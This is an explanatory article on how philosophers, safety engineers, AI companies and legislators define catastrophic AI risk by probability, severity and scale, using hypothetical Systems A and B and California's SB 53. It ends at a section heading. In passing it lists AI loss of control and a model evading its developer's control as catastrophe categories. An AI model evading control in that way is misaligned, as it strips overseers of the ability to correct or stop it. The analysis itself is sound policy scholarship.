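# Defining catastrophic AI risk by probability and scale of harm

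## Probability, severity and scale in the idea of catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system will cause, or help somebody cause, harm on a very large scale. Legislators, AI companies and the people who collect reports of AI failures all need to distinguish catastrophic harm from other harm, but they draw the line in different places. Much of their disagreement is older than AI and concerns what counts as a catastrophe: how many people must suffer, how badly and how suddenly, and whether the event has to be unlikely.

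On 11 November 2000, a funicular taking skiers up the Kitzsteinhorn, a mountain near Kaprun in Austria, caught fire in a tunnel, and 155 people died. The governor of Salzburg called it a "catastrophe of unprecedented proportions", as Swissinfo's *Up to 172 feared killed in Austrian train fire* reported at the time, and the chancellor announced country-wide mourning, according to DW's *Chronology of the Kaprun Tragedy*. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson compares these deaths with the 552 on Austrian roads in what he takes to be the same year, more than three times as many. He observes that few people would call the road deaths a catastrophe, and that Austrians had seen the steady fall in the annual number as cause for celebration.

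Stefánsson misdates the fire to 2010, and the figure of 552 road deaths is for that year. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) gives 976 road deaths for 2000, the year of the fire. The correction makes the puzzle harder, because more than six times as many people died on the roads that year as in the fire, an average of 155 roughly every 58 days. The good news about the trend still holds, since road deaths had already fallen from 1,558 in 1990.

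### Risk, outcome and incident

Stefánsson treats a risk as a pair of a probability greater than zero and an outcome that the person deciding considers worse than the status quo. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six is the pair (1/6, death). Often part of the pair is unknown. Smokers know which outcome to fear, but nobody can give an individual smoker an exact probability of lung cancer, and with radically new technologies both the probability and the outcome may be unknown. A catastrophic risk is then any probability greater than zero of a catastrophic outcome, so a one-in-a-billion chance and a 90% chance of a catastrophe both qualify.

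Risk analysts usually want one number instead of a pair. They multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here each h is the size of a possible harm and each p is its probability. If h counts deaths, the sum is the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes this as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, although it entered risk analysis only with a nuclear reactor safety study of 1975. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a language model that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This figure is useful but omits information, since a 1% chance of losing $500,000 has the same expected cost as a certain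 loss of $5,000. People who argue about catastrophe very often disagree about whether to treat such cases as equal.

Probability applies before an event, while afterwards investigators have an outcome to classify. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), bases its definitions on this distinction. It defines an AI hazard as an event or series of events in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and an AI incident as one in which the system did lead to harm, directly or indirectly. A near miss is therefore a hazard. The most severe category is the "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

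That definition does not include how likely the disaster was beforehand, which seems sensible for people who have to classify events after the fact. To add improbability as a criterion, they would have to reconstruct what people believed before the event. In the case of Kaprun, it is not obvious whether to use the beliefs of the operator, the passengers, or an engineer who had inspected the train.

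### Severity, numbers, timing and reversibility

The word "scale" covers several different properties of harm. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, from its type to its geographic reach. Arguments about catastrophe depend mostly on four properties. The first is severity per person, which can range from a bruise to a lost job to death. The second is the number of people affected. The third is concentration in time, meaning whether the harm arrives within an hour or over a decade. Harm concentrated in time is often concentrated in place too, though a cyberattack could hit hospitals on three continents in one afternoon. The fourth is reversibility, meaning whether the victims, or the society around them, can recover.

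A death on the road is as severe as a death in a burning train, and more people died on the roads. So if the fire was a catastrophe and the road toll was not, the reason must be that the fire's deaths were concentrated in one event, or something that tends to come with concentration, such as shock or the loss of many people from one community on one day.

The American judge and legal scholar Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, points out that the 2005 flood in New Orleans killed about 1/250 as many people as the Indian Ocean tsunami of the previous December, but still caused an enormous loss. A definition that counted only deaths would rank the flood far too low.

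Harm can be irreversible for an individual or for a whole society. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies. Austria could recover from 155 deaths, or from 976, but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, the usual term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Someone who holds that catastrophes are special because they cannot be undone should say which level they mean, since an ordinary fatal car crash is also irreversible for the people it kills.

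### Three readings of "low-probability, large-scale event"

Catastrophes have a reputation as low-probability, large-scale events. The phrase can be a definition, a generalisation or a comparison, and these have different consequences.

Posner's 2004 definition of catastrophe restricts the word to an event "believed to have a very low probability of materializing". Stefánsson quotes only the other half of Posner's sentence, about a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) quotes the whole sentence. Taken strictly, the probability condition has odd results. If seismologists put the chance of a great earthquake at one in a thousand and then learned that it was more likely than not, the earthquake would stop being a potential catastrophe, even though it would threaten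 the same people in the same buildings.

Posner does not seem to have followed the strict version himself. In the 2008 chapter he calls the New Orleans flood "a comparable event" to the tsunami, although its probability "was known to be high". That makes sense if improbability is a generalisation about the disasters that policymakers neglect, since a generalisation can have exceptions. A harm that happens every year could then still be a catastrophe, though an unusual one.

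Whether a probability is high or low depends on the period and the purpose, and most people who call a probability "low" mention neither. In Posner's example, the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual probability of the flood at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years. Posner calls this high, though many people would call 0.33% low. Weitzman gives a ballpark chance of 5% that the world warms by more than 10°C within about two centuries if governments tighten climate policy only gradually. He stresses how uncertain such numbers are, and in a single sentence he describes the probability of a disastrous collapse of planetary welfare as both "nonnegligible" and "tiny".

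In the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's account, when two risks have the same expected deaths, the more catastrophic one has the larger death toll and the lower probability. In Stefánsson's illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. The lower probability follows from holding expected deaths equal, since a risk that kills more people when it strikes must then strike less often. The comparison does not establish whether either risk is a catastrophe.

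### System A and System B

Two hypothetical AI systems each cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year. System A has a billion users and adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death to each, perhaps through occasional bad medical advice, so about 1,000 people scattered around the world die every year. System B kills nobody in most years, but each year it has a 1% chance of causing one event that kills 100,000 people (0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths).

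| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected deaths over ten years | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in ten years | practically none | about 90% |
| Deaths in one event | usually 1 | 100,000 |

The 90% is the chance of ten years in a row without the event, 0.99¹⁰, if the years are independent. The event has about a 9% chance of happening exactly once in the decade and about a 0.4% chance of happening more than once. System A's outcomes vary much less. If its deaths are independent, the ten-year total will nearly always be within a few hundred of 10,000. System B's ten-year total will never be 10,000, because it can only be zero, 100,000 or, very rarely, a larger multiple of 100,000.

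A single user might have no reason to prefer one system to the other. Suppose System B also has a billion users and would kill a random 100,000 of them. Each user's yearly chance of dying is then 1% of one in ten thousand, or one in a million, the same as with System A. The systems differ only in whether the deaths happen together. After ten years, however, a regulator who waits for incidents would most likely have seen no deaths from System B and 10,000 from System A. The regulator would see System A's deaths only if someone had traced them to the system, which would be hard because each user's added risk is so small.

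The three readings classify the two systems differently. If low probability is part of the definition, System A's deaths don't qualify, because they are close to certain. System B's event qualifies only if 1% a year counts as very low, and that is three times the annual figure Posner called high for New Orleans. If the phrase is a generalisation, System B looks like a typical case, but System A could still be a catastrophe or not. If the phrase is a comparison, System B is the more catastrophic of the two, even if nobody would call either one a catastrophe.

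### What depends on the label

California's SB 53, a state law, and the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, attach legal consequences to the term "catastrophic risk" and define it in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition does not require the risk to be improbable. Under the federal bill, probability matters later, when an assessor judges whether a developer has done enough. The model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

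The bill's use of the term "catastrophic risk" affects which developers have duties. Coverage depends on computing power, revenue and spending on AI, but the official who may raise those thresholds must aim them at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing such risks and report any that arise from their models. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised would also be reportable, as would some events that need not hurt anyone, such as a loss of control of the model.

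The label "catastrophic" also affects when a government may stop a model. Under the bill described in Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A separate House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

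If System B is a frontier model and its event would happen in one of the listed ways, it exceeds the FRONTIER bill's death threshold by a factor of 2,000. System A kills a thousand people every year but probably presents no catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, unless someone can show that more than 50 of those deaths would arise from a single incident. Other laws might still apply to it.

Writers take four competing positions on what counts as a catastrophe. Some, including the philosopher Martin Peterson, call any outcome catastrophic if it is bad enough to cross a threshold. Others require one concentrated event; the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, speaks of "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms can also accumulate into a catastrophe. A fourth group drops the catastrophe threshold and looks for serious harm to individuals and their rights. They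 disagree about whether a loss is worse when it happens all at once, when to count many harms from one system as a single harm, whether an AI catastrophe is improbable (and whether anyone can know), and what should trigger an incident report.

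## Catastrophe as harm above a severity threshold

On the threshold view, an outcome is a catastrophe if its harm is severe enough, whatever its probability. Probability matters later, when people decide how to respond to the danger.

The view has a formal version, which Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, developed and Stefánsson restates in its simplest form. It starts from a utility function, a scale that gives each outcome a number for how desirable a person or a society considers it. Write uᵢ(o) for the number that person or society i gives to outcome o. For each such scale there is a threshold n, and

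o is catastrophic for i if and only if uᵢ(o) ≤ n

The formula does not include probability. The subscript i indicates whose point of view is used, because the same event can be a catastrophe for one party but not for another. In Stefánsson's examples, a toddler's death is typically a catastrophe for the parent but not for society, and the Kaprun fire was a catastrophe for Salzburg but not for the world. Utility can cover anything people care about, so the ruin of a city like New Orleans counts as harm in addition to the deaths.

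Peterson also considers more complex versions, which measure how far an outcome falls below the best possible outcome or below the highest expected utility available. Some economists use a similar definition, in which a catastrophe either takes consumption below a fixed level or reduces it by a fixed amount. These two tests can give different results, because a poor country might fall below the fixed level after a modest loss, while a rich country could lose far more and stay above it.

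### Why leave probability out

The main argument for the threshold view, that an earthquake doesn't stop being a catastrophe when it becomes likelier, also matters for law. Suppose System B's developer had special duties because its event was both severe and very unlikely. Engineers then find a fault and raise their estimate of the event's probability from 1% to 40% a year, which raises expected deaths to 40,000 a year. On the strict reading of Posner's definition, the event would no longer count as catastrophic, and the duties would lapse just as they became most useful. On the threshold view, the event was catastrophic all along, and the new estimate makes it more urgent.

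Someone who wants to keep the improbability condition could classify likely disasters as emergencies and apply other rules to them, but those rules would need their own severity threshold.

People can also often say how bad an outcome would be before they can say how likely it is. Stefánsson criticises Keeney's comparison of risks because it requires exact probabilities, so nobody can use it to decide whether the risks from AI or geo-engineering are catastrophic, although these are standard examples of catastrophic risks. Peterson's definition requires only a judgement about the outcome, which is usually more stable than an estimate of its probability. For example, training a model to refuse questions about weapons makes an attack less likely but doesn't change how many people a successful attack would kill.

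The drawback is that the label alone is not enough to decide what to do. Someone who maximises expected utility, calculated like expected harm but with utilities in place of harms, picks the option with the highest total regardless of the threshold. If utility is minus the number of deaths and the threshold n is −10,000, System B's event falls far below it and a single death from System A does not, yet both systems have an expected utility of −1,000 a year. Peterson argues that decision rules that give catastrophes special weight also face logical limits. Institutions can still use the label for other purposes, such as deciding how much testing a product needs or who has to approve it, as safety engineers have done for decades.

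### Severity and probability in safety engineering

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard's severity and probability separately. They put the worst credible result into one of four severity categories and choose a probability level, from "frequent" (likely to occur often in the life of an item) to "improbable" (so unlikely that one can assume it may never occur). A matrix then combines the two ratings into a level of risk.

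| Severity category | Injury | Money lost | Risk if frequent or probable | Risk if occasional | Risk if remote | Risk if improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
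| Marginal | Injury that costs working days | $100,000 to $1 million | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Environmental damage can also put a hazard into a category. A hazard that becomes less likely moves to the right along its row. A catastrophic hazard therefore never counts as low risk, however improbable it is, unless engineers eliminate it. In US military programmes, the level of risk determines how senior the official who accepts it must be.

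This standard also has the lowest catastrophe threshold of any discussed here, since one death is enough. Both hypothetical AI systems would fall in the top row. System A's risk is high because its deaths are frequent. System B's event has an almost 10% chance of happening over ten years, which would also make its risk high on the standard's illustrative figures.

Aviation regulators go further and set a maximum frequency. The American and European rules for large aeroplanes define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that no single failure can cause such a condition and that each one is "extremely improbable", which by convention means no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Low probability is a requirement that the design must meet, not part of the definition. A control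 failure that could bring down an airliner would still be catastrophic if it happened once in a thousand hours, but the airliner would fail certification.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Past experience suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours. Their guidance describes the number 100 as an arbitrary assumption.

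System B's 1% a year is about one event per 880,000 hours of continuous operation, a rate more than a thousand times the aviation limit. The comparison is loose, because the aviation limit applies to each aircraft and System B is one system serving the whole world. But System B could kill several hundred times as many people as a full airliner carries.

### Company thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks also start from severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

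Probability plays a separate and fairly weak role at this stage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability, such as skill in cyberattacks, only if it creates a "plausible" risk, meaning that somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. The risk must also be measurable and new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm that is not immediate and can be remedied therefore falls outside the categories that OpenAI tracks most closely.

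OpenAI cannot measure the harm from an attack that has not happened, so it tests what its models can do. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes in a range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. The rating is a judgement about capability, which makes severe harm possible. The likelihood of that harm also depends on who gets access and on the safeguards.

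The framework may soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun rewriting it because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing version to classify Astra.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The death threshold in OpenAI's older framework is at least forty times as high. OpenAI acknowledges in the newer document that the definitions may differ, and it calls the older framework the foundation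 of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Under the newer framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of several kinds of risk, including weapons and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Such caution is easier when the category does not depend on a probability estimate.

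Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic scale, a threshold much the same as OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The severity of the possible harm determines which models the promise covers, and deciding whether a risk is "acceptable" involves its probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and provides for risk reports and external review of them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capabilities,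 setting "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures.

### Global and existential thresholds

Researchers who study global catastrophes use far higher thresholds. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* counts a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as large enough, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They leave the range in between vague, and System B's 100,000 deaths fall within it.

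*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, along with severe disruption to the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for risks that affect approximately 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people, but still allow recovery. Whether an event meets this threshold can depend on what "affect" means. The 1918 influenza, one of the paper's historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, or roughly 3% to 6% of the people then alive, so it reaches 10% only if the count includes people who fell ill and survived.

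Existential catastrophe is at the top of the scale. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that human extinction is too narrow a definition. The loss might be nearly as great if a nuclear war reduced the survivors to permanent subsistence, or if a totalitarian regime took permanent control of the world. She therefore counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is close to as bad as premature extinction. She notes that this definition works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which is doubtful on some views in population ethics.

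Greaves then has to choose whether to measure the loss after the fact or before it. In one of her cases, a global dictatorship takes over and has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Under an after-the-fact definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if most of the future's value is actually lost, so people living under the regime could not be certain that it was one. A before-the-fact definition uses expected value. If a free future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship 2 and extinction 0, the takeover reduces expected value to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98, a loss of about 97%. The takeover therefore counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if the regime later falls.

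The after-the-fact version also has odd results in the other direction. Helping somebody across the road could change which people come into existence, and one of them might found a dictatorship a century later. The helpful act would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this refutes the definition, but she prefers the before-the-fact version, with the added condition that the loss is permanent. Leaving permanence aside, an event qualifies if

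(E₀ − E_event) / (E₀ − E_extinction) > α

where E₀ is the expected value of the future on present evidence, the other two terms are its expected value if the event happened or if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α is a "large fraction". The evaluator has to ask what the event would cause, and ignore what it would merely reveal. Otherwise the discovery that an existing dictatorship was permanent would count as a catastrophe, when the catastrophe was the takeover.

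Although this definition looks like a threshold on severity, and its probabilities concern what would follow the event, the chance of the event itself also matters because it affects E₀. Suppose a takeover would reduce the value of the future from 100 to 3. If the takeover has a 1% chance, E₀ is about 99, and the takeover destroys 97% of it. If the chance is 90%, E₀ is 12.7, and the takeover destroys only 76% of it. Greaves suggests that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%. At 90%, the takeover would stop being an existential catastrophe once its probability passed about 72%, and at 50% once it passed about 97%. The same fault counts against putting improbability in the definition.

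Greaves suggests judging the extreme case, in which everyone already knows the event has happened, by the probabilities that held beforehand. This works less well for a disaster people had expected for years. A simple fix is to compare the future with the event to the future without it. The loss in the example is then 97%, regardless of the event's probability.

### What the thresholds imply about the value of a life

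Several thresholds give both a number of deaths and a sum of money, and a harm that reaches either one counts as catastrophic. If the two figures mark the same point on a utility scale, as Peterson's definition requires, dividing the money by the number of deaths gives an implied monetary value per death.

| Source of the threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
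| OpenAI, governance framework | more than 50 | $1 billion | about $20 million |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | thousands, including grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, too small | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, large enough | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |

The $100 million figure assumes that "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. Other readings give values between about $20 million and $450 million. California's law also counts serious injuries towards its 50, so its $20 million is a value per casualty. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at a little over $13 million.

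The implied values per death differ by a factor of about a hundred, and inflation since 2008 explains little of that. They also do not rise with the size of the disaster, since the largest threshold in the table has the lowest value. The monetary thresholds may measure somewhat different things, because property damage is narrower than economic loss, and a $10 trillion loss would itself cause deaths. Still, the authors most likely chose round numbers for deaths and money separately, without trying to make them equivalent.

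Separate thresholds for deaths and property damage can misclassify incidents. Under OpenAI's governance framework, an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage falls below both thresholds, while one with 51 deaths and no property damage exceeds the threshold for deaths. The first incident is worse unless a death is valued at more than about $82 million. Combining deaths and money on one scale would solve the problem, but someone would have to openly state a dollar value per death.

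### Arbitrary cut-offs and uncounted outcomes

Critics can reasonably object that any cut-off is arbitrary. Stefánsson points out that on Peterson's definition, an outcome with a utility of exactly n would stop being catastrophic if it became even slightly better, so one more survivor could change its classification. This is hard to reconcile with the view that catastrophes differ in kind from other bad events.

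Greaves considers the vagueness of α desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord, who also leaves his thresholds vague but insists that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Philosophers can leave the threshold vague, but a regulator needs a number. The regulator's best defence is that the number is arbitrary only within a range. A speed limit of 50 km/h is no more correct than one of 48, but both are better than 150 on a street with a school. Engineers can also use several grades of severity, as in the military standard, so that an outcome just below "catastrophic" is still "critical".

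This reply works for a threshold with a settled purpose, but it does not explain why one threshold is 50 deaths and another is 10 million, which is 200,000 times higher. Different purposes probably account for most of that gap, since a state deciding which risks a company must manage has reason to set a much lower threshold than a scholar studying threats to the whole world. But they poorly explain the differences in the value assigned to a death, so the charge of arbitrariness seems right there.

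The other objection is that Peterson's definition applies to outcomes but does not specify what counts as one outcome. Stefánsson imagines a higher speed limit that leads to 155 additional road deaths over four months. Because those deaths result from one decision, it makes sense to treat them as a single outcome, which could be a catastrophe even though no individual crash was. If the same number of deaths had no common source, it might be more natural to treat them as many outcomes, none of them catastrophic.

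System A could count as catastrophic or not, depending on whether its deaths are added together. One reason to add them is that they all follow from a single decision to release the system. But they happen in separate conversations with separate users, and each death alone is far below any threshold that a whole society would set. The period also matters, because 1,000 deaths in a year fall short of OpenAI's "thousands" while 10,000 in a decade do not. Defenders of the threshold view can reply that this problem is not unique to their definition, since every definition based on the number of victims needs a rule for counting them, but they still have to supply the rule before they can classify System A.

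## Catastrophe as a single concentrated event

Others hold that losses amount to a catastrophe only if they occur together in a single event. On this view, System A's deaths never qualify, however many accumulate, because no single event connects them. The threshold view lacked a rule for deciding which deaths to add together, and such a rule is central to this definition.

Keeney expressed the idea of catastrophe as a single concentrated event mathematically in 1980, Posner put it into words in 2004, and American legislators have been writing it into law since 2025. They have slightly different views of what it means for harms to occur together.

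### Keeney's comparison of risks

Keeney compared risks with each other. Write a risk as (p, k), where p is a probability and k is a number of deaths. In the form in which Stefánsson gives the definition,

(p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if pk = p′k′ and k > k′

Over a year, System A is almost certain to kill about 1,000 of its users, while System B has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. Both have 1,000 expected deaths, but System B is more catastrophic because its possible toll is larger. The length of the period makes no difference to this comparison as long as System B's event is unlikely to happen twice in it. On a single day, System A kills 2.7 people on average, and System B has a 1 in 36,500 chance of killing 100,000, which is also 2.7 expected deaths.

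This ordering tracks how far the death toll can stray from its average. If m stands for the expected deaths pk, the variance of the toll is

p(1 − p)k² = m(k − m)

and with m fixed, that grows with k. System B's yearly toll has a standard deviation of about 9,950 deaths. System A's is about 32, if its deaths are independent.

Whether a death toll varies is separate from whether the deaths happen together. Suppose System A's thousand deaths all came in one explosion every 1 July. Most people would find that more catastrophic than a thousand scattered deaths, but the pair would still be (1, 1,000), so Keeney's definition would not rank it higher. Or suppose a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 patients during the year, one at a time, in separate homes. Its pair is the same as System B's, although nobody would witness a disaster. Keeney's k is the number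 of deaths that depend on the same chance event, wherever and whenever they occur.

The definition also ranks two risks only when their expected deaths are exactly equal. If System A killed 1,001 people a year, neither system would count as more catastrophic. Stefánsson thinks this restriction is fair given that Keeney wanted to isolate catastrophe aversion. A catastrophe-averse person, choosing between risks with equal expected deaths, prefers the one whose deaths would not all come together. If expected deaths differed, someone might prefer one risk only because it had fewer of them.

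Stefánsson is less willing to treat k as a simple death count. Some losses of life destabilise society more than others, and often that is what makes them catastrophic, so he interprets k broadly, perhaps as total loss of welfare. A disaster that killed every doctor in a small country would then have a higher k than one that killed the same number of people at random. This seems right, but the definition loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive, because applying it now requires measuring welfare.

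### Posner's break in the flow of events

Half of Posner's definition requires the harm to be so large and abrupt that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. One can apply this test without estimating probability or using his separate condition that the event have a low probability.

System B fits easily because it causes no deaths for years and then 100,000 at once. System A's deaths are part of the flow of events. Even its launch would probably go unnoticed, since about 60 million people die worldwide each year and another thousand would raise that figure by less than 0.002%. Stefánsson reaches the same conclusion about his Austrian example, in which the train fire broke with what came before but the road deaths did not.

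He adds that neither Keeney's definition nor Peterson's requires such a break, since one death more or less can change how two risks rank under Keeney's. Posner's definition is at least based on the visible gap that people seem to have in mind when they call a catastrophe different in kind.

The definition's weakness is the word "seem". If System B's event struck every spring, by the fifth year it would belong to the flow of events, and on a literal reading it would no longer be a catastrophe, even though it still killed 100,000 people each time. Suddenness also needs a timescale. The 1918 influenza came in waves over about two years, which is sudden to a demographer but rather slow to someone following the daily news. Stefánsson calls it a global catastrophe, and hardly anyone would disagree, but a company that has to know whether a law applies to it cannot rely on how sudden an event seems.

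### California's definition, clause by clause

Legislators kept the idea that catastrophic harm is concentrated, but they defined it by a numerical threshold and a single event instead of by how sudden it seems. Most of the American texts are modeled on SB 53, which became law in California on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the wording.

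California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "foreseeable and material risk". The law defines neither adjective and sets no minimum or maximum probability. In negligence cases, "foreseeable" covers roughly what a reasonable person would anticipate. The meaning of "material" is less clear. In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of a possible merger depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a Californian court applied the same test, a small chance of 100,000 deaths would be material, while an equally small chance of 51 serious injuries might not be. A more probable disaster would also qualify more easily, which is the opposite of how probability works in Posner's condition.

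The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause, so the clause could cover an attack by terrorists who had a chemist and a laboratory as well as a model's help. Storage is presumably included because thieves could copy a badly protected model and use it to do harm.

To meet the size threshold, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold even if nobody dies. Most people who cite the threshold shorten it to "50 deaths", which makes it sound higher than it is. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 million of equipment and reduced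 a company's market value by $20 billion would not meet the threshold unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", but "incident" is not among the law's twelve definitions. The law does define "critical safety incident", the term for events that developers must report. That definition doesn't clarify what "incident" means, because one kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the definition of catastrophic risk itself uses the word "incident".

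The phrase "arising from" suggests that only the harm's origin has to be single. A terrorist could release an engineered virus once, in one airport, and people could die of it in forty countries over the next two years. Excluding those deaths would make little sense in a law whose opening findings mention biological attacks. So the law most likely requires the causes to be concentrated, which is closer to Keeney's k than to Posner's suddenness.

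Cyberattacks will be harder to classify. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Almost everyone would readily call it one incident because it started from one corrupted software update. But suppose a model broke into 400 hospitals over a year, one after another, and seriously harmed one patient at each. A court could see one campaign or 400 incidents, and the wording supports either. Many small failures of one system at the same moment would raise a similar problem.

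Finally, the incident must involve the model doing something on this list:

- giving expert-level help to somebody who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

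The list excludes System A more firmly than the single-incident rule does. Even if a court treated all its deaths as one incident, careless medical advice is not help with a weapon or an escape from control, and no prosecutor would charge it as murder. The list also excludes some highly concentrated disasters. Suppose a model helps run a power grid under human supervision, and an accidental error blacks out a cold region in January and kills 5,000 people. The disaster is sudden, has one origin and kills a hundred times the threshold number, but the model did nothing on the list. California's definition covers only concentrated harms of the kinds that worried the legislature, which named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings.

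The exclusions narrow the definition slightly further. One covers information already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot provides the same information. One could also argue that clear instructions differ in form from the same facts scattered across 200 scientific papers. Another exclusion exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The exclusion for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, without materially contributing to it, repeats what the main definition already settled, though it may have reassured software companies.

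By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk", so its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same until the legislature amends the law. Because the law does not index the dollar threshold to inflation, its real value will fall while the 50-person threshold stays fixed. At 3% inflation, $1 billion loses half its value in about 23 years.

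### How 50 people became the standard

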